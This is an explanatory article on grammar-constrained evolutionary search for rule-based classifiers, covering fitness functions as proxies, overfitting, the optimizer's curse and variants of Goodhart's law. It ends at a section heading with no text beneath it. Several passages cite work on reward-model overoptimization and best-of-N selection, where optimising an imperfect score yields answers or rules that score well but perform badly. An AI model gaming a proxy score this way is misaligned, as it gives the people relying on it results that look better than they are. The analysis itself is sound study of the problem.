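# When a grammar-constrained search for a classifier optimises the wrong fitness function

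## What does a grammar-constrained search do, and what is it asked to maximise?

A classifier is a procedure that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. It might label an email "spam" or "not spam", or a patient "ill" or "well". Some classifiers are large neural networks whose workings nobody can read. Others are short rules such as "count the patient as ill if the marker is above 60", where the marker is a blood test reading. Much of the appeal of such a rule is that a doctor can check it against medical knowledge before relying on it.

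Instead of writing a rule by hand, a designer can specify a small formal language of permitted rules and have a program search it for the rule that scores best on past cases. A grammar, which is a set of production rules, defines which expressions belong to the language. A grammar-constrained search is any search for a high-scoring expression among those a grammar allows, and the fitness function is the numerical score that the search maximises.

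That score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that ought to rise and fall with the intended objective, which is what the designer wants the classifier to achieve. The objective might be that fewer patients die of a disease caught late, but no program can calculate that from a spreadsheet of old cases, so the search maximises the proxy instead. Where a higher score does not bring the objective closer, the search can return a rule that scores very well but fails to achieve the objective.

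### Writing down the permitted rules

The grammars used in these searches are usually context-free. *HyGenar* (2025), a paper on generating grammars from a few examples, gives the standard definition of such a grammar as a quadruple (V, Σ, Π, S). V is a finite set of non-terminals, which are placeholders to be replaced. Σ is the set of terminals, the words that appear in the finished text. Π is a finite set of production rules, each of which replaces one non-terminal with a string of symbols regardless of the symbols around it, which is why the grammar is called context-free. S is the non-terminal from which every expression starts. The language of the grammar is the set of all strings of terminals that the rules can produce from S.

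Here is a toy grammar for a clinic, in the usual notation, with a bar between alternatives and the options numbered from zero:

```
rule      ::= (0) condition | (1) condition AND rule | (2) condition OR rule
condition ::= (0) variable above number | (1) variable below number
variable  ::= (0) age | (1) marker
number    ::= (0) 20 | (1) 40 | (2) 60
```

Two of the three options for a rule contain another rule, so rules can grow without limit. Twelve rules have one condition (two variables times two directions times three numbers), 288 have two, and 6,912 have three.

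No rule in this language can mention blood pressure or set the threshold at 50, even if either would be useful. Botsas, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *Rule-based Evolutionary Bayesian Learning*, treat such restrictions as a way to add domain knowledge, because the user decides in advance what a plausible rule looks like. This is reasonable if the user's idea of a plausible rule is a good one.

### From integers to a rule

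Grammatical evolution, which Ryan, Collins and O'Neill (1998) introduced under that name, searches a grammar in a roundabout way. The evolving things are strings of integers, and the grammar translates each string into an expression. The translation always works on the leftmost placeholder. It reads the next integer, divides it by the number of options for that placeholder, and uses the remainder to pick the option. With the toy grammar, the string 9, 4, 7, 5 goes like this:

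| Integer | Placeholder | Options | Remainder | Expression after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | rule | 3 | 0 | condition |
| 4 | condition | 2 | 0 | variable above number |
| 7 | variable | 2 | 1 | marker above number |
| 5 | number | 3 | 2 | marker above 60 |

Many strings give the same rule. Changing the 9 to a 12 still leaves a remainder of 0, so the expression stays the same. O'Neill and Ryan (2001), in *Grammatical Evolution*, compare this to the genetic code, where several triplets of DNA letters stand for one amino acid. They count it as a benefit because silent changes let variety build up in the population without breaking rules that already work.

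Other small changes do a lot of damage. Changing the 9 to a 10 makes the remainder 1, which selects "condition AND rule". The remaining integers fill in "marker above 60", and then the string runs out with a placeholder still open. O'Neill and Ryan's method then wraps, meaning it rereads the string from the start. This doesn't help here, because the 10 selects "condition AND rule" again, and the expression becomes "marker above 60 AND marker above 60 AND ..." without end. Their system assigns the lowest possible fitness to a string that never yields a complete expression, and selection then tends to remove it.

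A completed translation is always grammatical, but it may not be sensible. The string 10, 4, 7, 5, 9, 3, 7, 6 produces "marker above 60 AND marker below 20", a legal rule that no patient can satisfy. *Example Individual* (1998), the worked example that accompanies the 1998 paper online, contains a similar case. It gives the result of its mapping as X + Sin(X), but redoing the arithmetic on its integers with its grammar gives X − X, which is zero for every input. The grammar controls only the form of a rule, so the fitness function has to weed out the useless ones.

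A grammar also makes the search more likely to produce some legal rules than others. Nicolau and Agapitos, in *Understanding Grammatical Evolution*, call a grammar "explosive" if at least one of its symbols has more recursive options than non-recursive ones. The toy grammar is explosive because "rule" has two recursive options and only one non-recursive option, so random integers extend a rule about two times in three. Each condition uses four integers, so a random string of ten completes a rule without wrapping only about 56% of the time. Listing the plain "condition" option twice would balance the grammar, but about half of all random rules would then be only one condition long. The set of legal rules would stay the same, since, as Nicolau and Agapitos stress, infinitely many grammars can specify one syntax, but the search would start from a different mix of rules.

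### The loop

Apart from this translation, grammatical evolution is an ordinary evolutionary loop. It generates strings, then repeatedly maps them to expressions, scores the expressions, and selects and varies the better ones. Žegklitz and Pošík (2015), in *Model Selection and Overfitting in Genetic Programming*, used grammatical evolution to build classifiers. Each run started with 500 random strings of up to 100 integers between 0 and 255. Their grammar produced arithmetic expressions, and a case went into the first class if the expression's value was below zero and into the second otherwise.

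The program chose each parent by drawing four candidates and keeping the best. Crossover then cut two parents and exchanged the pieces, and mutation replaced individual integers with random ones. Duplication copied a stretch of integers, and pruning removed integers that the mapping had not used. The program repeated these steps for 200 generations.

So one run scored about 100,000 candidate rules. One of the datasets described 569 breast masses, each malignant or benign, and the search used 70% of them, about 400 cases. With so many candidates and so few cases, a rule could easily score well by chance.

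One relative of grammatical evolution is tree-based grammar-guided genetic programming, which Whigham and (separately) Wong and Leung developed in the mid-1990s. It represents each candidate as a derivation tree instead of integers. The tree records which option replaced which placeholder, and crossover swaps branches that grow from the same kind of placeholder, so the offspring stay grammatical. The method is still in use. *Automated Grammar-based Algebraic Multigrid Design With Evolutionary Algorithms* (2026) applies it to the design of equation solvers, with the same cycle of random population, scoring, selection and crossover.

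If the grammar is small enough, a program can score every expression, so evolution is unnecessary. One grammar in Botsas and colleagues' paper allows only about 22,000 expressions (17 thresholds on the input and 81 on the output, with four comparison signs for each). Classical rule induction is greedier. It adds whichever condition improves the score most, stops when no addition helps, and moves on to the cases the rule does not yet cover.

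Newer methods drive the search in other ways. *Compact Rule-Based Classifier Learning via Gradient Descent* (2025) adjusts rules by small numerical steps, and reports classifiers with fewer rules and conditions in total than a genetic search produced. In *Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026), a language model drives the search for clinical decision rules within a formally defined space of branching and point-scoring programs. These methods differ a good deal in speed and in which rules they reach first, but they all favour candidates that score well on a finite set of cases, which is the source of the trouble with fitness functions.

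### What the score counts

Suppose the clinic has records of 100 patients, 20 of them ill, and applies "marker above 60" to each. Every patient falls into one of four boxes, and the table of the four counts is the confusion matrix:

| | Rule outputs "ill" | Rule outputs "well" |
|---|---|---|
| Patient is ill | 14 true positives | 6 false negatives |
| Patient is well | 4 false positives | 76 true negatives |

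Accuracy is the share of cases the rule classifies correctly, which is the true positives plus the true negatives divided by the total. Here that is (14 + 76) / 100, or 90%. Accuracy is the obvious fitness function for a classifier, and many searches maximise it or, equivalently, minimise the error rate.

Accuracy leaves out most of the information in the table. Suppose a second rule catches all 20 ill patients and raises 10 false alarms. It also scores 90%, so a search that maximises accuracy ranks the two rules equally, although a clinic especially worried about missing the disease would choose the second. Even a rule that never fires scores 80%, because it gets all 80 healthy patients right while missing all 20 ill ones. It would score 99% if only one patient in a hundred were ill.

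Fitness also depends on which cases are counted. Žegklitz and Pošík recall that early practice was to fit a model to all the available data and report its error on those same data. The reported error was often too low because the model had fitted noise and other small accidents of the data along with the general trend. This pattern of a small error after training and a large one on new cases is called overfitting.

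The standard remedy is to divide the data into three sets. The search uses the training set to find rules. The designer then uses the validation set to choose among the results, such as the best rules from several runs, and the test set only to estimate how well the chosen rule performs. Two sets are not enough if anyone has to choose between models, because a designer who picks the winner by its test score has used the test set to make the choice, and the winner's test error is then too low for the same reason as before.

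Held-out evaluation means scoring a rule on data that did not guide the search. This leaves less data for the search, and the test set can also be small. If the clinic splits its 100 patients 60/20/20, the test set will contain about four ill people, and one extra mistake will change the test accuracy by five percentage points.

### Three quantities and two gaps

Three different things can go by the name of "how good the rule is", and much confusion comes from sliding between them. For a rule r, let S(r) be its score on the sample at hand, P(r) its average score over the whole population from which the sample came, and V(r) its worth on the intended objective. If V is on the same scale as the other two, then

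S(r) − V(r) = [S(r) − P(r)] + [P(r) − V(r)].

The first bracket is the sampling gap. If "marker above 60" is right for 90% of the patients in the records and for 84% of all the patients the records represent, its sampling gap is six points. The second bracket is the specification gap, the difference between the rule's average score on the population and V, the rule's worth to the clinic. It is often impossible to put a number on V, because that would require deciding how many false alarms equal one missed cancer, so the equation is mainly useful for keeping the two gaps separate.

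The two gaps need different remedies. A sample of 100,000 patients would nearly eliminate the sampling gap of any particular rule, but it would not reduce the specification gap. A rule that misses six ill patients in every hundred people and a rule that misses none could still tie at 90% accuracy, however large the sample.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, make the same distinctions for machine learning in general, between the objective computed on a finite dataset, the objective over the full population, and the developer's true goal. They argue that in realistic conditions some discrepancy always remains between the first and the second, and between the second and the third. They call a mismatch between the population objective and the goal misspecification. For sampling, they use the standard notion of estimation error, which is closely related to the sampling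 gap but different. Estimation error is the difference in population score between the rule that is best on the sample and the rule that is best on the population, whereas the sampling gap is the difference between two scores of a single rule.

Both gaps concern a score that was computed as the designer intended, but a fault in the scoring code or the test set-up can also produce a high score. This is called an evaluator exploit. Suppose an arithmetic classifier contains the logarithm of (40 − age), which fails for every patient over 40. If the scoring code drops patients for whom the calculation fails and doesn't report it, the classifier's accuracy covers only younger patients. Nearly all of them are well, so a formula that outputs "well" for each of them gets a near-perfect score. Žegklitz and Pošík prevented this exploit by assigning an infinite error to any expression that produced a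 mathematical error. Designers have to anticipate such faults one at a time, and the search will try a great many expressions they never thought of.

### Goodhart's law

This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once it is made a target. The law was originally about monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began targeting the money supply to help control inflation, and each bank chose the monetary aggregate that had so far shown the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975, many of these relationships had broken down.

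In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted by a central-banking blog, the economist Charles Goodhart recalls that the breakdowns seemed worst for exactly the aggregates that the banks had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, he commented that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it for control. He describes this as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The more familiar version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 that a measure stops being a good one when people turn it into a target.

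Goodhart's law is usually explained by people's motives. Banks rearrange their business once the authorities watch a particular number, and teachers teach to the test. Strings of integers have no motives, so it is reasonable to ask whether the law applies to them.

A measure can fail as a target even when nobody games it, and the monetary example shows why. The banks selected the aggregate that had looked steadiest until then, but some of that steadiness was presumably luck, which could not be expected to continue. It is hard to say how much of the breakdown this explains, because there was also an oil shock and people did change their behaviour. The same mechanism can affect a grammar-constrained search, because it chooses among 100,000 rules using a fitness function, and any fitness function that is practical to compute tracks the goal imperfectly.

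*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents, describes four mechanisms behind the law, using a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Only the adversarial mechanism requires an opponent with its own aims. The regressional mechanism requires only an imperfect correlation between proxy and goal. The extremal mechanism arises when hard optimisation reaches candidates so unusual that the old correlation no longer holds among them. The essay describes this mechanism as especially worrying because a weaker search may show no sign of the problem.

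Mathematical work on Goodhart's law does not model motives. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) represents optimisation as considering only candidates whose proxy score exceeds some threshold, and then raising the threshold. The model is the same whether the candidates were found by evolution, enumeration or people. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) counts overfitting as an instance of the law. On that reading, the law covers both the sampling gap and the specification gap. In the sampling gap, the measure is the score on the training data and the goal is the average score on the population. In the specification gap, the measure is the population score and the goal is whatever the designer originally wanted. Maier and colleagues likewise note that their reasoning carries over from one pair of measure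 and goal to the other.

Maximising a proxy does not always fail. Majka and El-Mhamdi's scheme includes a case with no Goodhart effect, in which the proxy stays informative however high the threshold goes and the goal rises to its maximum. It also includes a strong case, in which pushing the proxy up drives the goal to its minimum. Which case applies to a search depends on how the errors in the proxy are distributed compared with the goal.

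## Why does the highest-scoring rule disappoint?

Even with a faultless fitness function, the top score in a large search is usually too high, because picking the highest of many scores favours rules that scored well partly by luck.

### Luck among useless rules

Suppose the clinic now has records of 200 patients, half of them ill, and the search scores rules unrelated to the disease. Each rule is correct for half the population, so any score above 50% is luck. The standard deviation of one such rule's measured accuracy is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points. The rule has a less than 3% chance of scoring 57% or more.

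A search that keeps the highest score gets many chances at that 3%. The best of 100 independent useless rules scores about 59% on average, and the best of 10,000 about 64%. (These are 2.5 and 3.85 standard deviations above 50%, the average maximums for that many draws from a normal distribution.) Testing a hundred times as many rules adds only five points to the excess over 50%, and quadrupling the number of patients halves it.

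How much this matters depends on how accurate the good rule is and how many useless rules it competes with. If the grammar contains one rule with a true accuracy of 75% among 10,000 useless ones, the good rule nearly always scores highest. If its true accuracy is only 60%, some useless rule outscores it about five times in six. In the second case, adding more useless rules raises the winning rule's score and lowers its true accuracy.

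For any fixed set of rules, the winner's score is too high on average whatever the distribution of scores. The maximum is never below the score of the truly best rule, so its average is at least that rule's true accuracy, and the winner's true accuracy cannot exceed that:

average S(winner) ≥ highest P(r) ≥ average P(winner).

So the winner's sampling gap is zero or positive on average, even though each rule's own score is unbiased. This effect is also called the optimizer's curse.

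*Multiple Comparisons in Induction Algorithms* (Jensen and Cohen, 2000) traces three known faults of rule-finding programs to this mechanism: they pick the wrong variable, they overfit, and they "oversearch", meaning that a longer search returns a worse rule. In each case the program compares many items by score, keeps the highest-scoring one, and doesn't adjust for how many it compared. For example, a program can pick the wrong variable because a blood marker with 100 possible thresholds gives the search up to 100 tries at a good score, while a yes/no question gives it one. A worthless marker can therefore outscore a modestly useful question.

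Jensen and Cohen discuss three ways to control the problem: Bonferroni adjustment, randomisation testing and cross-validation (a form of held-out evaluation). In a randomisation test, the designer shuffles the "ill" and "well" labels among the patients, reruns the whole search, and repeats this many times to see how well the winning rule scores when there is no real pattern to find. With 10,000 independent rules and 200 patients, that score would be about 64%, so a winner that scored 65% on the real labels would be weak evidence of a real pattern.

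### A bound on the sampling gap

Bonferroni adjustment rests on a simple piece of arithmetic, the union bound, which also limits how large the sampling gap can be. For one rule fixed in advance and n independent cases, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the measured accuracy is off by t or more to 2·exp(−2nt²). The probability that at least one of N rules is off by that much cannot exceed the sum of the N separate probabilities, which is 2N·exp(−2nt²). Setting this sum equal to a small number δ and solving for t gives

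t = √( ln(2N/δ) / (2n) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, no rule's score is off by more than t. This includes the highest-scoring rule, however the search chose it.

For 200 patients and δ = 5%, t is 14 points when N is 100 and 18 points when N is 10,000. These figures are larger than the average inflation of 9 and 14 points because they hold in 95% of samples and for any true accuracies. The toy clinic grammar has 7,212 rules of up to three conditions, so its t is also about 18 points. Reducing that to two points would take about 15,700 patients.

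N has to count every rule the search could have returned, which may be far more than it scored. Evolution uses the data to choose which rules to try next, so nobody can list its 100,000 candidates in advance. There are 256¹⁰⁰ possible strings of the maximum initial length that Žegklitz and Pošík allowed. With that N and 400 cases, t is 84 points, which is too large to be useful. Many of those strings translate to the same rule, so the right N is smaller, but hard to calculate.

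The inflation is smaller when rules are correlated. Rules from one grammar tend to resemble each other. For example, "marker above 60" and "marker above 60 OR age below 20" agree on most patients, so chance tends to raise or lower their scores together. In a simple model where every pair of useless rules agrees on seven patients in eight, their errors have a correlation of 0.75. The shared part of the error moves all the scores equally and gives no rule an advantage. The remaining part has half the original standard deviation, so the best of 10,000 rules scores about 57% on average instead of 64%. The union bound still holds, because adding up probabilities doesn't require independence, but it is looser.

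Offspring resemble their parents, so an evolutionary search tries fewer truly different rules, but this doesn't make an evolved rule safer than an independently drawn one. The parents have already scored well, partly by luck, and their offspring inherit some of that luck. A guided search can therefore reach a luckier rule than the same number of random draws would.

### How much of a high score is real?

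Useless rules are an extreme case, because all of their success is luck. In most searches the rules differ in quality as well, and a high score is evidence of both quality and luck. To separate them, write

S = V + D,

where S and V are a rule's score and worth, as before, and D is the discrepancy, the sum of the sampling gap and the specification gap. A positive D means that the score flatters the rule.

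Suppose that, across the rules in the search, V has mean μ and variance a, D has mean zero and variance b, and the two are independent and normally distributed. Then S has variance a + b. The covariance of V with S is a, because the D part of the score has nothing to do with V. For normal variables the best prediction of V from S is a straight line with slope equal to the covariance divided by the variance of S, so

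expected V, given a score of s = μ + [a / (a + b)] · (s − μ).

The fraction a / (a + b) is the shrinkage factor. If the rules' worth averages 60% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the discrepancy has a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the factor is 25 / (25 + 12.25), or about two thirds. A rule that scores 75% then has an expected worth of about 70%.

In the same example, the best of 10,000 rules scores about 84%, but its true performance is about 76%. That is still 16 points better than the average rule, so choosing it was correct, and the only mistake would be to expect it to perform as well as it scored.

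*Photons = Tokens* (2026), a paper on the physics and economics of AI, applies this model to benchmark scores. The gain from picking the best of N grows roughly as √(2 ln N), and the share of it that is real equals the squared correlation between score and goal. Because that share is fixed, the real gain and the remainder both grow without limit in this model. The paper stresses the growth of the remainder and calls it "pure gaming", but here the remainder is noise.

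Shrinkage can change which rule ranks first, but only if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose the search scores each rule only on the patients it flags. One rule flags five patients and is right about all five, and another flags 100 and is right about 90, so their raw scores are 100% and 90%. A common correction adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each rule's count. The scores become 86% and 89%, and the second rule wins.

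That correction is a Bayes estimate, which combines the data with a prior belief about how good rules usually are. *Embedded Agency* recommends Bayes estimates against this kind of disappointment but notes that they are often too hard to compute and are only as trustworthy as the prior.

The assumption of independence can fail too. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi show that for normal variables with covariance c between V and D, the factor becomes (a + c) / (a + b + 2c) at high scores. They assume that V varies more than D, which keeps the factor positive. Without that assumption it can be negative, for instance when a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, and a higher score then means a worse rule. Such a score is negatively correlated with worth across all the rules, so it was a bad proxy even before optimisation.

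### What more data can and cannot remove

If the sampling gap and the specification gap are independent, the variance of D is the sum of their variances. Only the sampling gap's variance shrinks with more data, in proportion to 1/n.

If the example also includes a specification gap with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the shrinkage factor with 200 patients is 25 / (25 + 12.5 + 12.5), or one half. It rises to 0.66 with 20,000 patients and to two thirds with unlimited data. Unlimited data removes the sampling error, but the specification gap would still lead the designer of a search over 10,000 rules to overestimate the winner by about eight points.

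Maier and colleagues divide a trained model's shortfall into three errors. Approximation error arises when the best rule in the grammar is worse than the best possible rule. Optimisation error arises when the search misses the rule with the best score on the sample. Estimation error comes from sampling. It is the only one that shrinks as cases accumulate, and only if the cases are a fair sample of the population, which real datasets often are not. All three errors concern the population score, so a misspecified fitness function adds a further error.

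### Four mechanisms

The shrinkage formula assumes that the discrepancy is the same kind of noise at every score. Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) describes four mechanisms, and only the regressional one meets this assumption.

Regressional failure occurs when picking the highest score also selects for error in the score. In their model, the score S is the true value V plus a normally distributed error, and they regard the effect as unavoidable because any inexact measure has some error to select for. Sampling is not the only source of this error. If a doctor entered the wrong diagnosis for some patients, the top-scoring rule will tend to be one that happens to agree with those mistakes.

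Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms of extremal failure, in which the usual relationship between score and worth breaks down at extreme scores. In one form, the designer's measure is a simplification that works only in the familiar range. For example, a fitness function might subtract a fixed penalty for each false alarm. That is reasonable for rules that raise ten alarms a week, but the search may settle on a rule that raises 300, which is more than the clinic can follow up.

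In the other form, the relationship between score and worth changes at some point. Suppose every rule that scores up to 90% uses the blood marker, and the only rules that score 99% use a column called "referred to oncology", which staff fill in after the diagnosis. The column is empty for a new patient, so those rules classify every new patient as healthy, which is right half the time if half the patients are ill. Worth rises with score up to 90%, then falls to 50% for the rules that score 99%.

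Causal failure requires an intervention. Suppose a rule classifies patients as ill if they have had more than five blood tests, which works because worried doctors order more tests. The clinic then introduces a standard set of tests for everybody, partly to supply its rules with data. The count is now high for all patients and no longer reflects doctors' worry, but the rule's score on the old records stays the same.

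A search that only chooses among rules doesn't intervene on anything, so by Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions it cannot cause this failure by itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of learned scores for chatbot answers, however, counts a case of pure selection as causal. In its example, longer answers may be better because informative answers tend to be both longer and better. A scorer therefore learns to reward length, and selecting for high scores then yields answers that are long but not good. The paper expects such cases to look much like regressional ones in experiments. Manheim and Garrabrant would class them as regressional or extremal failures that come from ignoring a shared cause.

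A spam filter suffers adversarial failure when senders learn which words it looks for and stop using them. Manheim and Garrabrant also include cases where incentives the designer created produce the adversarial behaviour. If a hospital paid wards according to how often the classifier was right, staff could record diagnoses that agree with it. *Embedded Agency* adds that a rich enough search space is bound to contain candidates that carry out adversarial strategies, though a grammar with two variables and three thresholds is far too simple for that.

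According to *Embedded Agency*, the mechanisms tend to appear in roughly this order as optimisation gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. If that is right, a designer who has dealt with lucky scores in a small search has learned little about how a bigger one will fail.

### When the discrepancy has a heavy tail

How badly selection on a proxy can fail depends on how often the discrepancy is very large. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values, though rare, are much more common than in a normal distribution. The usual example is a power law, in which doubling a large value divides its probability by a fixed factor. A very high score can come from high worth, a large discrepancy, or both. If the discrepancy D has a much heavier tail than the worth V, a large discrepancy is by far the most likely explanation.

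El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove theorems about this in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They keep only the top fraction α of candidates by score and study how the group's average worth, and the correlation between score and worth within it, change as α shrinks. They assume that V and D are independent, except in a worst-case construction.

In the easiest case, V is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and D follows an exponential distribution. If the average discrepancy is 0.05, stricter selection improves average worth until only the top 5% remain. After that, average worth stays at about 0.95 however high the threshold goes. An exponential discrepancy overshoots the threshold by the same average amount whatever the candidate's worth, so the scores at the top carry no information about worth. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law.

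If V and D are both normal, the correlation also falls to zero, but extremely slowly. When D's standard deviation is a quarter of V's, the score stays informative down to roughly the top one in 3,000.

A power-law discrepancy is worse. Suppose the density of D falls as the fourth power of its size and the threshold is 3. A candidate worth 0 passes only if D is at least 3, so the average score of such candidates is 4.5. A candidate worth 1 needs a D of at least 2, which gives an average D of 3 and an average score of 4. Among the candidates that pass, the worthless ones therefore score higher on average, and the correlation between score and worth turns negative. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a strong Goodhart's law. If V again lies between 0 and 1, average worth first rises as selection tightens and then falls back to 0.5, the same as choosing at random.

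When the discrepancy between score and goal is heavy-tailed, they suggest limiting how selective the search is. With a correlation of 0.9 between score and goal, they suggest keeping about half of the candidates, and with 0.99, the top 14%. Safely picking the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. These limits would be far too cautious for normally distributed discrepancies.

If worth has a power-law tail as well, the correlation among top scorers depends on which tail is heavier. It approaches 1 if V's tail is heavier and turns negative if D's is, though turning negative can take a very long search. In one numerical example, it happened only around the top one in four million, so a run that scored 100,000 candidates would have shown no sign of it.

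The worst case arises when the discrepancy between score and worth is no longer assumed to be independent of worth. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a discrepancy that averages zero and has the same variance at every level of worth, but whose tail is heaviest where worth is lowest. Maximising the score then drives expected worth to minus infinity. They also simulate a milder case, in which the designers of a recommendation algorithm underestimate how addictive its content is. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest measured score achieved 986 on the true goal, compared with 56,539 for the best available setting.

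Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) sort the outcomes by what finally happens to the goal. In their "benign" case the correlation vanishes but worth still rises to its maximum. In the "weak" case worth stays below some level short of its maximum. In the "strong" case it falls to its minimum, which is a stricter condition than the negative correlation of 2024, so some cases change their label:

| Worth V | Discrepancy D | Effect of ever stricter selection | Label by the 2024 definitions | Label by the 2025 definitions |
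|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Worth levels off below its maximum | Weak | Weak |
| Normal | Normal, smaller variance | Worth keeps rising, correlation fades | Very weak | Benign |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | Worth rises, then falls back to average | Strong | Weak |
| Power law with the heavier tail | Power law | Correlation approaches 1 | None | None |
| Exponential | Power law, largest where worth is small | Worth falls to its minimum | Strong | Strong |

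The last row is the 2025 paper's own example. Surprisingly, at a given threshold, worth falls faster when the discrepancy has a lighter tail. This is partly because the comparison fixes the threshold rather than the share of candidates that pass. With a lighter tail, fewer candidates reach the threshold, so getting there takes a longer search. The paper's formulas imply that when one candidate in a thousand passes, the expected worth of those that pass is about a thousandth of the average, whichever tail the discrepancy has.

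### Which results apply to accuracy and a finite grammar?

These tail theorems don't apply directly to accuracy, and infinite harm is impossible here. Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so if worth is on the same scale, the discrepancy lies between −1 and 1, and its tail cannot follow a power law, an exponential or a normal distribution indefinitely. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results with a bounded goal still assume an unbounded discrepancy. The theorems also describe a limit in which the threshold rises forever, but a threshold on accuracy stops at 100%, and in a grammar of 7,212 rules the strictest possible selection keeps one rule.

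The normal case is the best analogy for the sampling gap, because a score averaged over 200 cases has thin tails, so luck alone should act like ordinary noise. The analogy fails if the search changes the mix of candidates as it goes on, because the theorems hold the distribution of V and D fixed while selection gets stricter. In the 60% rule example, a longer search added only useless rules, and the winner got worse without any heavy tail. Something similar can happen when a search runs out of short rules and moves on to long ones. Manheim and Garrabrant note that evolution applies selection pressure differently from a threshold, since each generation determines which candidates are likely in the next.

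There is no reason to expect the specification gap to be thin-tailed, because it comes from the designer's choices and not from averaging. Scores can also be heavy-tailed if the fitness function is unbounded. For example, the ratio of true positives to false positives rises sharply as false positives approach zero.

Some results need no assumption about tails. The union bound requires only bounded scores and a finite list of rules, so it applies exactly, as does the inequality for the winner's average score. If every rule's score is within Δ of its worth, the winner's worth is within 2Δ of the best rule's, because the winner may be overrated by Δ and the best rule underrated by Δ. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives a related bound for choosing among a language model's answers, and that bound also grows with the scorer's largest error.

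A small average error gives much less protection. Suppose one rule in 10,000 is like the oncology rule, with a score of 99% and a worth of 50%, and every other rule's score is exactly right and below 99%. The root-mean-square error over all the rules is under half a point, so the fitness function looks excellent. A search that draws 100 rules at random has a 1% chance of finding a bad one, but a search that draws 100,000 is almost certain to find one and return it.

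In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove a result of this kind for a program that draws N answers from a language model, scores them with an imperfect learned scorer, and returns the top one. They assume that both the score and the true quality lie between zero and a fixed maximum, and they judge the scorer by its average squared error. Under these conditions, the method can get worse once N passes a critical threshold. In one of their experiments, on school mathematics problems, accuracy rose with N and then fell while the learned score kept rising. The theorem also applies to rules that a program draws independently from a grammar. It does not directly cover evolution, which would breed new rules from the oncology rule as soon as it appeared.

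*Embedded Agency* describes quantilisation, which limits the damage by choosing at random from the top fraction f of candidates instead of taking the best. If the average error over a trusted distribution of candidates is at most c, the expected overestimate is at most c/f. In the example, choosing at random from the top 1% of rules keeps the expected overestimate under half a point. If the clinic takes the single best of 10,000 rules, the bound rises to 49 points, and the overestimate reaches it if the list contains one oncology rule. The drawback of quantilisation is that the clinic gets a typical good rule and gives up the chance of the best one.

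Maier and colleagues argue from the tail theorems that strong Goodhart failure is plausibly the default for heavily optimised general-purpose AI, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The theorems cannot support the first claim for a finite grammar scored by accuracy. The second claim is more persuasive even there, because the breaking point depends on the worth of the top-scoring rules, which the designer has not measured. A designer who sees the best score rise from 90% to 99% cannot tell from the score that the rule's worth has fallen to 50%.

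## Does a smaller grammar or a shorter search give more trustworthy rules?

A smaller grammar allows fewer rules and a shorter search scores fewer of them, so with either one, fewer rules have the chance to score well by luck. But either can also make the result worse, because a small grammar may leave out the rule the clinic needs and a short search may never reach it.

### What a grammar determines

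A grammar determines whether the search can express the intended rule, how many wrong rules fit the same data, and which of several equally good rules the search finds first. Whigham, who helped develop tree-based grammar-guided genetic programming, used the term "language bias" for limits on what a search can express. Search bias makes a search favour some expressible rules over others.

Suppose the healthy level of the blood marker rises with age, so that a patient is ill exactly when the reading is higher than the patient's age. Ages and readings range evenly and independently from 0 to 80. The records contain both numbers, but the toy clinic grammar can only compare each with 20, 40 or 60. The best rules with one condition are "marker above 40" and "age below 40", and each is right for 75% of patients. "Age below 40" classifies every patient under 40 as ill, whatever the blood test shows.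 It scores well because the threshold for illness is low at these ages, and three quarters of these patients have readings above it.

Longer rules help up to a point. The rule "marker above 60 OR age below 60 AND marker above 40 OR age below 40 AND marker above 20" follows the true boundary in steps and is right for 87.5% of patients. No rule in this language can do better, because every rule treats all patients within a 20-by-20 block of ages and readings alike, and in four of the sixteen blocks half the patients are ill. The remaining 12.5% is approximation error, so more data does not reduce it.

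Adding the option "variable above variable" to the grammar would make the intended rule expressible, and would raise the number of rules with up to three conditions from 7,212 to 16,912. With 200 patients, the union bound on the sampling gap would rise from 17.7 to 18.3 points, a small increase that is well worth accepting for a perfect rule. But a designer rarely knows which option is missing, and may add fifty useless ones in the hope of including it.

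Useless options add rules that fit by accident. If half the patients are ill and none of the 7,212 rules has anything to do with the disease, about seven of them will still classify ten patients perfectly. In the enlarged grammar the number is about 17, and two more patients bring it back below seven. The number of patients needed to limit accidental fits therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules. But the number of rules grows exponentially with their permitted length, so without a length limit no dataset is large enough to prevent accidental fits.

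The order of the options in a grammar can settle a tie. If a program searches the toy grammar from top to bottom and keeps the first rule with the best score, it tries every "above" condition before any "below" condition. When "marker above 40" and "age below 40" tie for the best score on the records, it returns the marker rule. If the designer had written the "below" option first, the program would return the age rule, even with the same fitness function.

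Trying several grammars and keeping the one that gives the best result adds a second search to the search for rules. *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (Gordon and Desjardins, 1995) describes choosing a bias as a search through a space of possible biases. A grammar chosen by its training score may have scored best by chance, so this comparison needs a validation set too.

### Six grammars on 180 problems

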